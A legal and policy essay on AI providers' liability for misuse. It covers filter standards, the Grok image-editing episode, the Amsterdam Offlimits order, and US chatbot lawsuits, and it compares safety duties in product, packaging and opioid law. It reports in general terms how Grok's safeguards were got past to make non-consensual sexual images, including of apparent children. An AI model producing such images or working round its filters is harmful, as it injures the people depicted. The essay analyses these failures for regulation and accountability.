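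A parity rule suits a law that refers to the state of the art, but companies could save money by all improving slowly, since none would fall behind the others. A rival that refuses every photograph of a person could also set a standard that no useful app can meet, so the comparison has to include how often each app refuses legitimate requests. Small differences are also unreliable. If two apps each receive 3,000 test requests and one fails three times and the other six, chance could easily explain the difference.

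A duty to repair covers attacks that nobody foresaw, and it is the only one of these rules that applies between tests. It is too weak on its own, because a provider could launch an app with almost no filter and let victims find the failures one at a time. The deadline should run from when someone reports a bypass, even if no employee has read the report, and a repair should count only if it also blocks close variations of the bypass.

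For image editors, the best standard is probably a fixed refusal rate on secret test requests, including reworded ones, with a limit on false positives and a deadline for repairs. A provider that refused everything would exceed the limit on false positives, and one that only memorised old test requests would fail when the regulator replaced them. For help with biological weapons, it makes more sense to set a minimum effort that an attacker must need to get past the safeguards, because an attacker may need hundreds of answers and each extra day gives the provider another chance to notice.

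## How courts have treated safeguards and terms of use as defences

In March 2026 a judge in Amsterdam had to decide whether Grok's safeguards worked, but had nothing like a regulator's test to rely on. The evidence was mostly xAI's assurances and a campaign group's screenshots. American judges have so far mostly ruled on preliminary questions, such as which court should hear a case. Several of the best-known American cases concern harm to a chatbot's own users, so they show how courts treat a provider's defences but don't directly decide what the provider owes someone else, such as the colleague in the opening case.

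### The launch of Grok's image editor

Around 29 December 2025, Musk announced that users of X, his social network, could use Grok to edit pictures posted there. They could tag Grok's account to have it post the altered picture publicly as a reply, or click "Edit image with Grok" on any picture and share the result with another click. They could do this without owning the photograph or knowing the person in it.

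The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimates that Grok posted three million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January, or roughly 190 a minute. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The group extrapolated both figures from a sample of images, so they depend on how representative the sample was and on how the researchers judged what was sexualised and who looked like a child. The estimate leaves out images that users never posted on X.

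xAI and X added restrictions in stages:

- Around 4 January, xAI strengthened its safeguards against sexualised images of children, including filters on requests.
- Around 9 January, it limited image generation to paying users.
- On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothes such as bikinis.
- By 20 January, according to xAI, strict limits on such pictures applied worldwide.

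Restricting access to paying users made them easier to identify but didn't stop them from making the pictures. The measures of 14 January also had gaps. Two days later, The Guardian reported that it had been able to turn photographs of clothed women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis and post the results on X without any sign of moderation.

### The evidence before the Amsterdam court

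Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that combats online sexual abuse, wrote to xAI and X on 4 February demanding that they stop Grok from undressing people in images without their consent and from making child sexual abuse material. It got no reply, so it sued later that month. On 6 March the companies' lawyers answered that they "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok permitted either kind of image.

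The two sides met on 9 March. Offlimits said its tests could still produce such material but gave no details, and the companies' lawyers asked for the account, the tool, the exact prompts, the dates and the results. The request was fair, since engineers can hardly fix a bypass that nobody has described, but the companies had ignored Offlimits's first letter for a month. Later that day, Offlimits uploaded a photograph of a real person and had Grok make a video showing him in a sexual context. The prompt was fairly direct, and Grok didn't check whether he had consented. Offlimits sent examples to the companies on 11 March, the day before the hearing.

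On 26 March, Amsterdam's district court found that xAI hadn't given enough concrete evidence that its measures worked (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2026). The companies had pointed out that their terms of use forbid such content, but the judge mentioned those terms only when summarising the companies' case and gave them no weight as a safeguard.

The companies weakened their claim that Grok could no longer produce child sexual abuse material by also telling the court that nobody could guarantee 100% compliance. They said the January measures covered Grok's website and the version built into X, and the judge couldn't see why they had left out the separate Grok app. The video was the most damaging evidence, because Offlimits made it on the same day the companies' lawyers were still defending the safeguards.

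The companies replied that they had repeated Offlimits's prompts and that the version of Grok inside X had refused them. The judge wasn't persuaded, which seems right, because a refusal by one version of Grok shows little about the others, and engineers can block a known prompt without fixing the weakness behind it. The companies also said they hadn't tested prompts that mentioned a child's age because such tests are illegal. This is a real difficulty for any provider, but the judge held the lack of testing against them, since they couldn't know that something was impossible without trying it.

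Offlimits had less success with pictures of a girl it described as about 14. One was clearly sexualised but not explicit, and nobody could establish the girl's age because she wasn't a real person. The judge left open whether that picture was illegal. He or she found only that users could push Grok towards the legal limit, which left some doubt about the safeguards.

xAI had said that Grok didn't permit such images at all, so one counterexample was enough to disprove its claim. If it had instead claimed that 0.5% of forbidden requests got through, and had produced test records to support the figure, a single counterexample would have been consistent with the claim. A provider in a similar case would do better to admit a low failure rate and prove it, although it would then have to persuade the judge that the rate was acceptable.

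### The order and its penalties

The judge relied on a different law for each kind of image. Making sexual imagery of a real person involves processing that person's data, so making it without consent breaches the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An invented child has no personal data, so for child abuse material the judge relied on the Dutch law of civil wrongs, under which a company can act unlawfully by breaching unwritten standards of proper conduct.

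The companies argued that users make the images and that Grok is only their tool. xAI made the same argument when it sued one of its users. The judge found that the court could issue an order despite this argument. He or she reasoned that xAI controls what Grok can do, so it is the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is also liable for them alongside the users.

Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, compares the Amsterdam order with *Russmedia*, a December 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. The court held that an online platform shared responsibility under the GDPR for sensitive personal data in a user's post and couldn't rely on the EU's liability exemptions for platforms. The Amsterdam order goes further because Grok makes the picture itself, whereas the platform in *Russmedia* only hosted the post.

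The judge granted almost everything that Offlimits had asked for:

| Company | What the judge ordered |
|---|---|
| xAI | Stop making or distributing sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and stop making or distributing child abuse material in the Netherlands |
| X's Irish company, which runs X in Europe | Stop offering Grok on X while xAI breaches either prohibition |
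| X Corp, which runs X elsewhere | Stop offering Grok on X while xAI breaches the first prohibition |

X Corp's order is narrower because a Dutch court has no jurisdiction over pictures of invented people that circulate outside the Netherlands. Each of the three companies also had to explain to Offlimits in writing how it had complied. A company that disobeys would owe Offlimits €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. These penalties don't compensate the people in the pictures, and Offlimits hadn't asked for damages.

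The order protects only people who live in the Netherlands, but Offlimits (2026) says that its first prohibition applies worldwide in practice, because Grok doesn't check where the people in photographs live. xAI can't tell where someone lives from their face, so the safest way for it to comply is to stop Grok from undressing anyone in photographs.

Read literally, the order is stricter than the EU ban that followed the Grok episode. The ban requires reasonable and adequate safeguards, so the layered provider in the earlier example could comply even though 1.5% of reworded requests got through. If that provider were under the Amsterdam order and users made 1,000 such requests a day about Dutch residents, about 15 would succeed, and the provider would owe €100,000 every day until it reached the cap. The judge reasoned that the companies would pay nothing if they had made the images impossible,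 as they claimed. That reasoning is a fair answer to xAI, but it suits providers that describe their safeguards honestly poorly, because no filter is perfect. A later court might read the order less literally and excuse a rare failure that a company had fixed quickly.

The order took effect immediately, so the companies had to obey it even if they appealed. No appeal had been publicly reported by early December 2026, though one may have been filed.

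A British court may have to consider a similar remedy. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Labour MP Jess Asato wants an order compelling xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok. Permanence would matter because xAI changes its models often, and a new version can lose the protections of the old one.

### Terms of use in the American lawsuits over Grok

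The colleague never accepted any terms, but many people in Grok's pictures had X accounts, and xAI has used X's terms to influence where they can sue.

Ashley St. Clair filed her design-defect suit in a New York state court. xAI moved the case to federal court and sued her in Texas, alleging that she had broken X's user agreement by suing in New York. St. Clair told Fortune (2026) that the terms didn't apply because her claim concerned pictures other people had made of her, not her own use of X. In June a federal judge in New York enforced the clause that sends disputes to Texas. In July the court refused to pause the transfer while St. Clair asked an appeals court to intervene, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026).

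The ruling decides only where the case should be heard. No judge has held that X's terms excuse xAI from liability for the pictures. Still, a distant court can raise a victim's costs. X's terms have directed lawsuits to northern Texas since November 2024, although the company is headquartered outside that district. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that this was a form of "judge shopping".

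A proposed class action in California tests the same clause on people with different connections to X. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) reports the central allegation, that xAI knew the danger to women and girls but failed to build safeguards. Three of the four plaintiffs used X. One is an Ohio woman who posted a photograph of herself on 1 January and says Grok published at least six altered versions over the next two days. The fourth isn't alleged to be a user. She says her father used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a child, and nobody shared those images on X.

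According to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026), xAI argues that the three users each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice about new terms and then kept using their accounts. Their lawyers reply that xAI hasn't produced a screenshot of either sign-up screen, and that one plaintiff joined in 2009, when the terms didn't bind users to later changes. xAI has asked the judge to move the case to Texas and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. The fourth plaintiff most resembles the colleague, and xAI's argument based on the terms is weakest against her.

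Even people who use Grok may not have agreed to its terms. Austin Skaggs, a Californian, accused xAI of passing his private conversations with Grok to other companies. xAI asked to move that case to Texas too. Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused in August 2026 because Skaggs hadn't received clear enough notice of the terms. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* (2026) describes a sign-up page with four large buttons and, far below them, a line of grey text on a black background stating that anyone who continued agreed to the terms. The links to the terms were white, like some of the ordinary text, and on the chat page they weren't underlined.

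xAI had called the notice a "prominent banner". Freeman replied that using those words didn't make it one. She did accept that someone who creates an account and uses it repeatedly should expect some terms to apply, but held that this expectation can't replace a visible notice. A compulsory tick box would probably have avoided the dispute. Freeman distinguished St. Clair's case because St. Clair had conceded that she saw the terms.

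The decision concerns privacy and the choice of court, and it depends on the design of two pages. It still matters for misuse because a provider that sues a user or seeks an indemnity from them has to prove that the user accepted the contract. A provider can easily fix its sign-up page for new users, but it may need fresh consent from all existing users.

### Chatbots and harm to their own users

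*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the leading early ruling on whether a chatbot counts as a product. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. Garcia sued the app's maker, its founders and Google. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let almost all the claims continue, according to *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability* by the Center for Humane Technology, which supported Garcia's side.

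Conway held that the app could be a product for claims about defects in its design, such as a missing age check, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. She also wasn't prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. At this point in an American case, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim, so Conway didn't decide whether the app was defective or caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided either question.

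The colleague would call a missing nudity filter a design defect, like a missing age check. The provider would answer that she is really complaining about a picture, which is a form of expression. Conway's distinction helps the colleague if she can point to a precaution the app lacked, because she would then be criticising how the app works, not the message of any one picture. The distinction is harder to apply when a filter exists but fails, because the parties then have to discuss which pictures it should have blocked.

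In *Raine v. OpenAI*, OpenAI relied on its terms of use as part of its defence. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued the company in a California state court that August, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son and gave him information that helped him to die. In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing the death and attributed the harm at least partly to misuse and unauthorised use. It cited terms that forbid use by under-18s without a parent's consent, use for self-harm, and attempts to get around safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

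An answer sets out what a defendant intends to argue, so it isn't evidence that any court accepts the defence. The argument about age is weaker, because a provider that knows teenagers use its service should expect some to do so without permission, and a rule gives them little protection if nobody checks that it is followed. The 100 referrals are better evidence, because they show that a safeguard was operating. But they could also hurt OpenAI. If its system detected the same danger in the same account 100 times, the company had many chances to do something more effective, just as repeated refusals about one photograph should alert an image service.

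OpenAI's defence would fit the man in the opening case, who meant to harm somebody else, better than it fits a teenager in distress. But the person suing is the colleague, who broke no terms and didn't misuse anything. The provider therefore can't blame her for the harm and can only argue that the man was the sole cause.

OpenAI has already won one case brought by a third party. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued for defamation after ChatGPT gave a journalist a false embezzlement story about him. In May 2025 a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because ChatGPT warns users that it can make mistakes. The court reasoned that a reader who had seen those warnings, and who had other reasons to doubt the story, wouldn't reasonably take it as fact. It also found no proof of negligence, because OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and Walters offered no evidence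 of what a more careful developer would have done.

The warnings helped to defeat Walters's claim even though he hadn't agreed to them or seen them, because the harm in defamation depends on what readers believe. A warning can't prevent the harm of a fake nude in the same way, since the picture will humiliate the person it depicts even if viewers know it is fake. The court's treatment of negligence is more relevant to image tools. It counted OpenAI's precautions as evidence of care, and Walters lost partly because no one had established what other precautions were possible. A victim of an image generator can now point to competitors with better filters to show what was possible.

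Public authorities have an advantage over individual plaintiffs because user agreements don't determine where a state may sue. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies in January 2026 under the state's consumer protection law, over harm to children who used the app. California's attorney general is investigating Grok's sexual images, and the city of Baltimore sued over Grok in March. These authorities can seek changes to a service on behalf of people who don't know they appear in its images. The allegations in a complaint are not proof, and neither are the claims in OpenAI's answer.

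### Interim orders and findings of liability

The rulings differ in how far each court went and in what it left undecided.

| Case | Type of decision | What the court decided | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Offlimits v. xAI* | Interim order | xAI hadn't shown that its safeguards worked | Whether xAI is liable for the images |
| *St. Clair v. xAI* | Choice of court | The clause in the terms applied to her | Whether Grok was defective |
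| *Skaggs v. xAI* | Choice of court | The terms didn't bind a user without clear notice | Whether xAI broke privacy law |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Refusal to dismiss | An app's design can be the subject of a product claim | Whether the app was defective |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Final judgment for the provider | The text wasn't defamatory in context, and nobody had proved negligence | How the same reasoning applies to images |

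None of these courts let a provider escape a claim merely because its terms forbade what the user did. The terms have mattered most for where a case is heard, and only against people who had accepted them. Safeguards have had more influence on the substance of the claims. They helped OpenAI in Georgia and could have helped xAI in Amsterdam if xAI had proved that its safeguards worked.

The two courts expected that proof from different sides. Walters had to show what OpenAI should have done better, and lost because he couldn't. Offlimits had to raise a justified doubt about Grok's safeguards, and xAI then failed to remove it. The difference probably has more to do with the type of case than the country. A judge in interim proceedings has to act quickly to prevent further harm, while a court that awards damages can wait for expert evidence and internal records.

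When deciding whether to grant an interim order, a court also considers who can prevent future harm, and xAI's control over Grok was enough to satisfy that test. A claim for damages concerns who should pay for past harm, so the colleague would also have to prove causation, her loss and, in most claims, fault. A provider could therefore lose an interim application but defeat a claim for damages if a court decided that the man alone had caused her injury.

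American plaintiffs can seek court orders too, but a law that requires safeguards may face a constitutional challenge. A federal appeals court has blocked Minnesota's law against tools that digitally undress people in photographs, in a case involving xAI, according to The Jakarta Post's *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

The Amsterdam findings don't bind a Dutch court that later hears a full claim for damages, but that court could examine the same evidence. This includes the weeks-long delay between Grok's launch and xAI's main safeguards, and the video that Offlimits made after xAI had denied that such a video could be made.

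## What safety-by-design duties in product law require

Product law already has detailed rules on what a maker must do about predictable misuse by its customers. Judges have only begun to treat AI systems as products, as in *Garcia*. But a court deciding whether an image app needed a better filter can draw on decades of cases about tyres, power tools and medicines, in which makers also blamed users for ignoring the instructions.

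### A reasonable alternative design

American product law varies by state, but many courts consult the Restatement (Third) of Torts. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, published this summary of the law on defective products in 1998. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm and the product isn't reasonably safe without it. The commentary *Restatement Third, Torts* adds that the safer design must have been available when the maker sold the product. It also notes that the overwhelming majority of courts weigh a design's risks against its benefits, much as under the Hand formula.

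Suppose the provider in the opening case had launched its app with no filter, only terms of use that forbade nude edits. Its competitors already used a filter that cost $200,000 a year, stopped 95% of nude edits and wrongly blocked 1% of lawful ones. The colleague would present that filter as the alternative design and show that it would probably have stopped the man's request. The provider could reply that the blocked lawful edits count against the filter, but at 1% they probably wouldn't outweigh the harm the filter would prevent.

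This requirement is controversial because a victim without engineers may struggle to describe a better product. Steenson (1998) notes in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* that Minnesota doesn't require plaintiffs to prove a feasible alternative. The burden is fairly light for nude edits, since the colleague can point to competitors' products. A victim of a fraudster's email would have much more trouble naming a filter that could have stopped it.

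The time-of-sale rule protects makers from being judged in hindsight. A 1990 car isn't defective just because somebody invented a better brake in 2020. An online service has no single date of sale, and the man used whatever version was running that day. It seems fair to ask which filters were available when the app made the picture, because the provider could have added one at any time until then.

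### Foreseeable misuse

In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, the 1963 case that began modern American product liability, California's Supreme Court referred only to a product that was "unsafe for its intended use", as In Compliance Magazine recounts. An AI provider could easily satisfy that rule by saying its image editor was intended only for holiday photos. Courts have since extended the duty to misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee. A chair maker has to expect people to stand on its chairs, though it doesn't have to prepare for every conceivable misuse.

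Nude edits clearly meet this test, so the provider's better argument is that the man deliberately wronged somebody else, while a person who stands on a chair is merely careless. American law sometimes treats that difference as decisive. In 2005, Congress shielded gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns. The statute still allows claims over defective designs, but it treats a shooter's deliberate crime as the sole cause of the injury. AI providers have no such statute. Guns are also an imperfect comparison, because a gun that fires at a person has worked as designed, while an editing tool can do everything its lawful customers want without undressing anyone.

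### Why a warning doesn't replace a filter

The Institute's previous Restatement, from 1965, was more favorable to makers who relied on instructions. Under its comment j, a seller who gave a warning could assume that people would read and follow it, and a product that was safe if they did so was not defective. *Remove Child Before Washing* describes an obvious conflict between that comment and comment l in the newer Restatement. Comment l requires a maker to design a risk out of a product if it can reasonably do so and a warning would leave a significant part of the risk in place. It adds that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design".

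In 1998, the Texas Supreme Court ruled for a man who had ignored a prominent warning against mounting a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim. The warning included a picture of an exploding tyre throwing a person into the air. His tyre exploded and left him with permanent brain damage. According to FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability*, his lawyer argued that the manufacturer should have used a safer design that other tyre makers had already adopted.

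The provider that relied on its terms is in a weaker position than the tyre maker. Someone who reads a warning that a tyre may explode has a strong reason to obey it, because he is the one who would get hurt. A man who obeys terms that forbid nude edits gives up something he wants in order to protect a colleague who will never see those terms. The tyre maker could at least argue that the victim had ignored a clear warning, but the colleague received none. Even under comment j, the provider could hardly claim to have assumed that a man who wanted a nude would obey a rule against making one.

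Comment l also helps providers, because adequate instructions and warnings will normally be enough if no alternative design can reasonably avoid a risk. A provider whose chatbot polished a fraudster's email could therefore argue that its rule against fraud was all the law could require.

### Compliance as evidence

Under Section 4 of the Restatement, a product that violates a safety regulation is defective with respect to the risks the regulation addresses. A product that complies can still be defective, but the maker can use its compliance as evidence that it is not. The AI LEAD Act would apply much the same rule to AI systems.

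If a state regulation required image apps to block 90% of forbidden requests in an official test, an app without a filter would violate it, and there would be no need to debate alternative designs. Suppose a second app blocks 92%, but its provider could have bought a filter that blocks 99% for a little more money. The provider can tell the jury that its app passed the test, but the jury can still find it unreasonable to let through eight times as many forbidden requests as the better filter would have.

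Supporters of safe harbours want to remove this uncertainty, and section 4 partly allows it. A court may treat compliance as conclusive if the regulation is recent, addresses the exact design in dispute and resulted from a thorough process. A provider that passed a demanding attack test last month would have a good case for that treatment, but one that had only followed its own published policy would not, because that policy isn't a regulation.

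### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, new European liability rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under a 1985 directive. But a product that its maker substantially modifies counts as new, so most AI services will probably come under the new rules quickly.

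The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes a manufacturer liable for damage caused by its defective product, even if it was not at fault. Software is a product, even if customers only use it online, and the provider of an AI system is its manufacturer. Information isn't a product, so the colleague would have to base her claim on the app's design, not the picture's content, a distinction the judge also drew in *Garcia*. If the app runs on another company's defective model, she can claim the full amount from either company.

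In the EU, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. The existence of a better product doesn't by itself prove that another is defective, so a competitor's filter is slightly weaker evidence than it would be in America. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

The provider's best argument is that the public isn't entitled to expect protection from unlawful misuse. Under Recital 31, foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or a child's behaviour. Recital 46, which explains when a court may presume a defect, limits foreseeable use to what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Making a nude image of a colleague is predictable but often unlawful, so the provider could argue that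 it isn't foreseeable use.

The colleague can point out that the safety EU law requires is part of the definition of a defect, and that the ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate material requires safeguards against this misuse. Recital 55 also keeps a maker fully liable when somebody, usually a criminal, exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability in a defective product. Her reading seems stronger, though judges will have to settle it.

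Once she has proved a defect, the man's part in the harm doesn't reduce the provider's liability to her. If her losses come to €40,000, the provider owes her €40,000 and can try to recover some of it from him under national law. Under the AI LEAD Act, the provider would owe only the share of the harm that its own conduct caused.

**Proof.** The colleague must prove the defect, her damage and the link between them, but a court can order the provider to disclose its evidence if her claim is plausible. If the provider refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered, and the ban may count as such a rule. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect is likely. The provider can rebut each presumption. In *Europe Is Looking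 To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them*, Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2026) object that a victim can demand documents only after she has sued, so she may give up or settle before seeing them.

**Undiscoverable defects.** A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what its own engineers knew. This "state of the art" is narrower than the one in the EU ban, which concerns how good a safeguard is. A provider could use the defence against a completely new jailbreak, but one could answer that everyone knows filters have undiscovered holes. The defect must also remain undiscoverable for as long as the provider controls the product, so the defence becomes much weaker once somebody publishes the jailbreak. Member states can withdraw the defence for particular kinds of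 product.

A maker can usually defend itself by showing that a defect arose after the sale, unless the defect comes from software within its control or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A company that runs an image service therefore can't excuse months of inaction on a jailbreak by showing that the jailbreak was discovered late.

Neither a contract nor national law may limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person. A $200 cap in the terms has no effect on such a claim, even if the claimant is a user who accepted it. The rule would also prevent a member state from adopting a safe harbour like Ball's for damage that the Directive covers.

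But the Directive covers only some kinds of damage, and most harm from fake nudes isn't among them.

| Harm | Does it support a claim under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| Humiliation and loss of privacy from a fake nude | Not by itself |
| Medically recognised depression that the fake nude causes | Yes |
| Savings lost to a fraudster who used a chatbot | Probably not, because this is pure economic loss |
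| Family photos that AI-written malware destroys | Yes, for the cost of restoring them |
| A company's records that the same malware destroys | No |

The colleague therefore has a strong claim if a doctor diagnoses her with an illness, and almost none if she is only ashamed and angry. Even with a diagnosis, whether she is compensated for suffering in addition to therapy and lost wages depends on national law. She can still use privacy and data protection law, which the Directive does not affect.

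Two other EU laws affect what counts as safe. The General Product Safety Regulation requires consumer products to be safe in normal and reasonably foreseeable use, and breaking its requirements can trigger the presumption of a defect. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of connected products and software to build in cybersecurity and deal with vulnerabilities after sale. Neither law was written to address fake nudes. A prompt that gets past a nudity filter doesn't expose anyone's password, so a court might not treat the filter's weakness as a cybersecurity vulnerability.

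### Child-resistant packaging

Design law requires products to be reasonably safe but, unlike American packaging law, doesn't specify how many determined users they must withstand. The Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970 led to rules for about 30 categories of medicines and household products. As *Chasing red herrings* recounts, the packages must be "significantly difficult" for children under five to open, but the statute doesn't require that no child can ever open one.

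The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Testing procedure for special packaging* (2015) describes the test:

1. A tester takes two children, aged 42 to 51 months, to a quiet place they know, such as their nursery school, and hands each an identical package.
2. The children have five minutes to open it. They may bang it, pry at it, watch each other and discuss what to do.
3. If either child fails, the tester opens another package in front of them at normal speed, without explaining how.
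4. The tester tells any child who hasn't tried it that using teeth is allowed, and the children try for another five minutes.

The tester starts with 50 children and adds groups of 50 if the result is unclear. A package must stay within both limits to pass.

| Children tested | Openings allowed in the first 5 minutes | Openings allowed in the full 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 15 |
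| 150 | 18 | 25 |
| 200 | 30 | 40 |

With 200 children, up to 15% may open the package within five minutes and up to 20% within ten. These limits match the general pass marks in the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs*. The limits are stricter for smaller groups because chance affects their results more. If 15% of all children could open a package within five minutes, a group of 50 would meet the five-minute limit less than 5% of the time, assuming each child's result is independent. A package fails immediately if 11 of the first 50 children open it within five minutes or 15 within ten.

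In a parallel test for adults, a hundred people aged 50 to 70 get five minutes to open and close a package using only the printed instructions. They then get one minute with an identical package, and at least 90% must succeed both times for the package to pass. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) introduced this older panel. The previous panel was aged 18 to 45, so a cap could pass even if many older customers couldn't use it.

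Usability affected safety as well as convenience. In older poisoning data from the US public health agency CDC, adults had failed to close the cap properly in 18% of incidents and had moved the medicine to another container in 25%. The US environmental regulator, EPA, agreed with the Commission that more people would buy and properly use packages that were easier to open. An image filter that blocks too many lawful edits can fail in the same way, by driving photographers to a tool without one.

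Child-resistant packages have probably saved many lives. Deaths of children under five from the regulated products fell from 216 in 1972 to about 24 a year in 2016–2018, according to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities from 1972 2018*. Better emergency care and safer medicines may explain some of that fall. A Commission study estimated that the packaging alone had reduced yearly child deaths from prescription drugs by 45% and saved about 460 lives since 1974, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Child-Resistant Packaging a Proven Lifesaver* (1996).

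They achieved this without being childproof. *Paediatric poisoning fatalities* describes the caps mainly as a way to delay a child until an adult can step in, and notes that more than half of child poisonings still involve medicines in packages that meet the standard. An imperfect barrier can therefore be well worth requiring, at least where someone nearby is likely to intervene during the delay.

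The Commission doesn't approve packages in advance. Manufacturers certify their own, and anyone who follows the procedure may run the test. The Commission's staff recommend a new test when the materials or manufacturing process change, or when people report incidents. A regulator of image apps could adopt the retesting recommendation fairly easily, but self-certification would be riskier because providers change their models often and have much to gain from a lenient tester.

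### Abuse-deterrent opioids

Some people who misuse prescription painkillers crush the pills so that they can snort or inject them. Drug companies have responded with pills that are hard to crush or that become less rewarding when someone tampers with them. The FDA's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015), guidance from the US medicines regulator, recommends four categories of study for a company that wants to describe its product as abuse-deterrent:

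- **Laboratory tests** measure how much effort it takes to defeat the deterrent, with methods from kitchen tools to more sophisticated chemistry.
- **Pharmacokinetic studies** measure how much of the drug reaches the blood, and how fast, after tampering.
- **Clinical studies of abuse potential** ask experienced recreational users how much they like the drug, without telling them which version they took.
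- **Postmarket studies** examine whether abuse, overdoses and deaths actually fall once the product is on sale.

In the clinical studies, volunteers rate how much they like the drug, commonly on a scale from 0 to 100 with 50 as neutral. If *c* is a volunteer's highest score for the ordinary drug and *t* is their highest for the tampered deterrent version, the reduction is (*c* − *t*)/(*c* − 50). A volunteer who gives the ordinary drug 90 and the tampered version 70 has a reduction of 20/40, or 50%. This measure is more useful than whether tampering is possible, because a pill that people can crush may still discourage abuse if they don't enjoy it.

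The FDA compares a new pill with those already on the market instead of setting a fixed pass mark, and it expects the standard to change as products improve, much like a parity rule for filters. It also warns that "abuse-deterrent does not mean abuse-proof", and may revise a product's label if the product deters less abuse in practice than expected. According to Pharma Now, the guidance still governed branded products in May 2026, when four of them carried abuse-deterrent labels.

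The best-known test of the idea is Purdue's August 2010 reformulation of OxyContin, its long-acting painkiller. Cicero and Ellis (2015), in *Abuse-Deterrent Formulations and the Prescription Opioid Abuse Epidemic in the United States*, surveyed 10,784 people entering treatment for opioid addiction. The share who had abused OxyContin in the past month dropped from 45.1% in early 2009 to 26.0% by late 2012, and then stopped falling.

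Interviews with a smaller group suggest why. Of 88 people who had used both the original and new versions of OxyContin, 30 had found ways to keep snorting or injecting it, 38 had switched mainly to swallowing it, and 20 had always mainly swallowed it. One participant learned how to defeat the new pill by searching the internet. Among 153 people who had abused the original version, only five said the change had led them to stop taking drugs, while 51 had replaced OxyContin with something else. Of the 37 who identified the replacement, 26 named heroin.

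That group was small and chose to take part, but national data point in the same direction. In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before the reformulation. They found that heroin deaths rose most where misuse had been highest, and they found less evidence of any fall in total opioid deaths. They attribute much of the later rise in heroin deaths to the reformulation.

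Other researchers are less sure. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* calls the findings on causation mixed and cites work that dates the move to heroin before 2010. Cicero and Ellis think the reformulation can't fully explain the move, because heroin use kept rising after OxyContin abuse had levelled off. Alpert told the American Economic Association that the reformulation might still reduce the number of people who start abusing opioids.

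In 2020, most members of an FDA advisory panel concluded that the reformulated OxyContin pill had meaningfully reduced snorting and injecting but not overall opioid abuse or overdoses (The Hospitalist, 2020). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Revamped OxyContin hasn’t curbed abuse and overdoses, experts say* (2020), one panel member thought the evidence was fairly poor, and the pill does nothing to stop people from swallowing it whole, the most common route of abuse. Laboratory tests had correctly indicated that the pill would be harder to crush, but they couldn't show how addicted people would respond to it.

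### How far the comparison holds

Packaging and opioid rules give regulators good models for testing image filters. Both rely on tests by motivated people instead of an engineer's checklist, and both accept that some testers will succeed. The demonstration in the child test is especially useful because it lets regulators measure how well a package holds up after children have been shown how to open it, as a filter must once a jailbreak is public.

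Postmarket studies like the FDA's could also show something most AI testing doesn't, namely whether a better filter at one image service only sends users elsewhere. A regulator could find out by tracking victims' reports and traffic to nudifier sites. If users did move, the filter would still have some value, but there would be a reason to apply the same duty to the other services.

The pass marks themselves don't transfer well to AI safeguards, because people share jailbreaks much more easily than young children share ways to open a cap. If 20% of children can open one, the other 80% don't quickly learn how from them. The opioid case is closer, since drug users do exchange methods online, but each of them still has to get the pills and apply the method.

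The provider of an online service can also repair it after launch, whereas a manufacturer that discovers a weak bottle cap can change only future bottles, not the millions already in people's homes. The law can therefore reasonably demand more of the provider after launch, as the Directive does by making it liable for missing updates. Open-weight models that people have already downloaded are more like pills and bottles.

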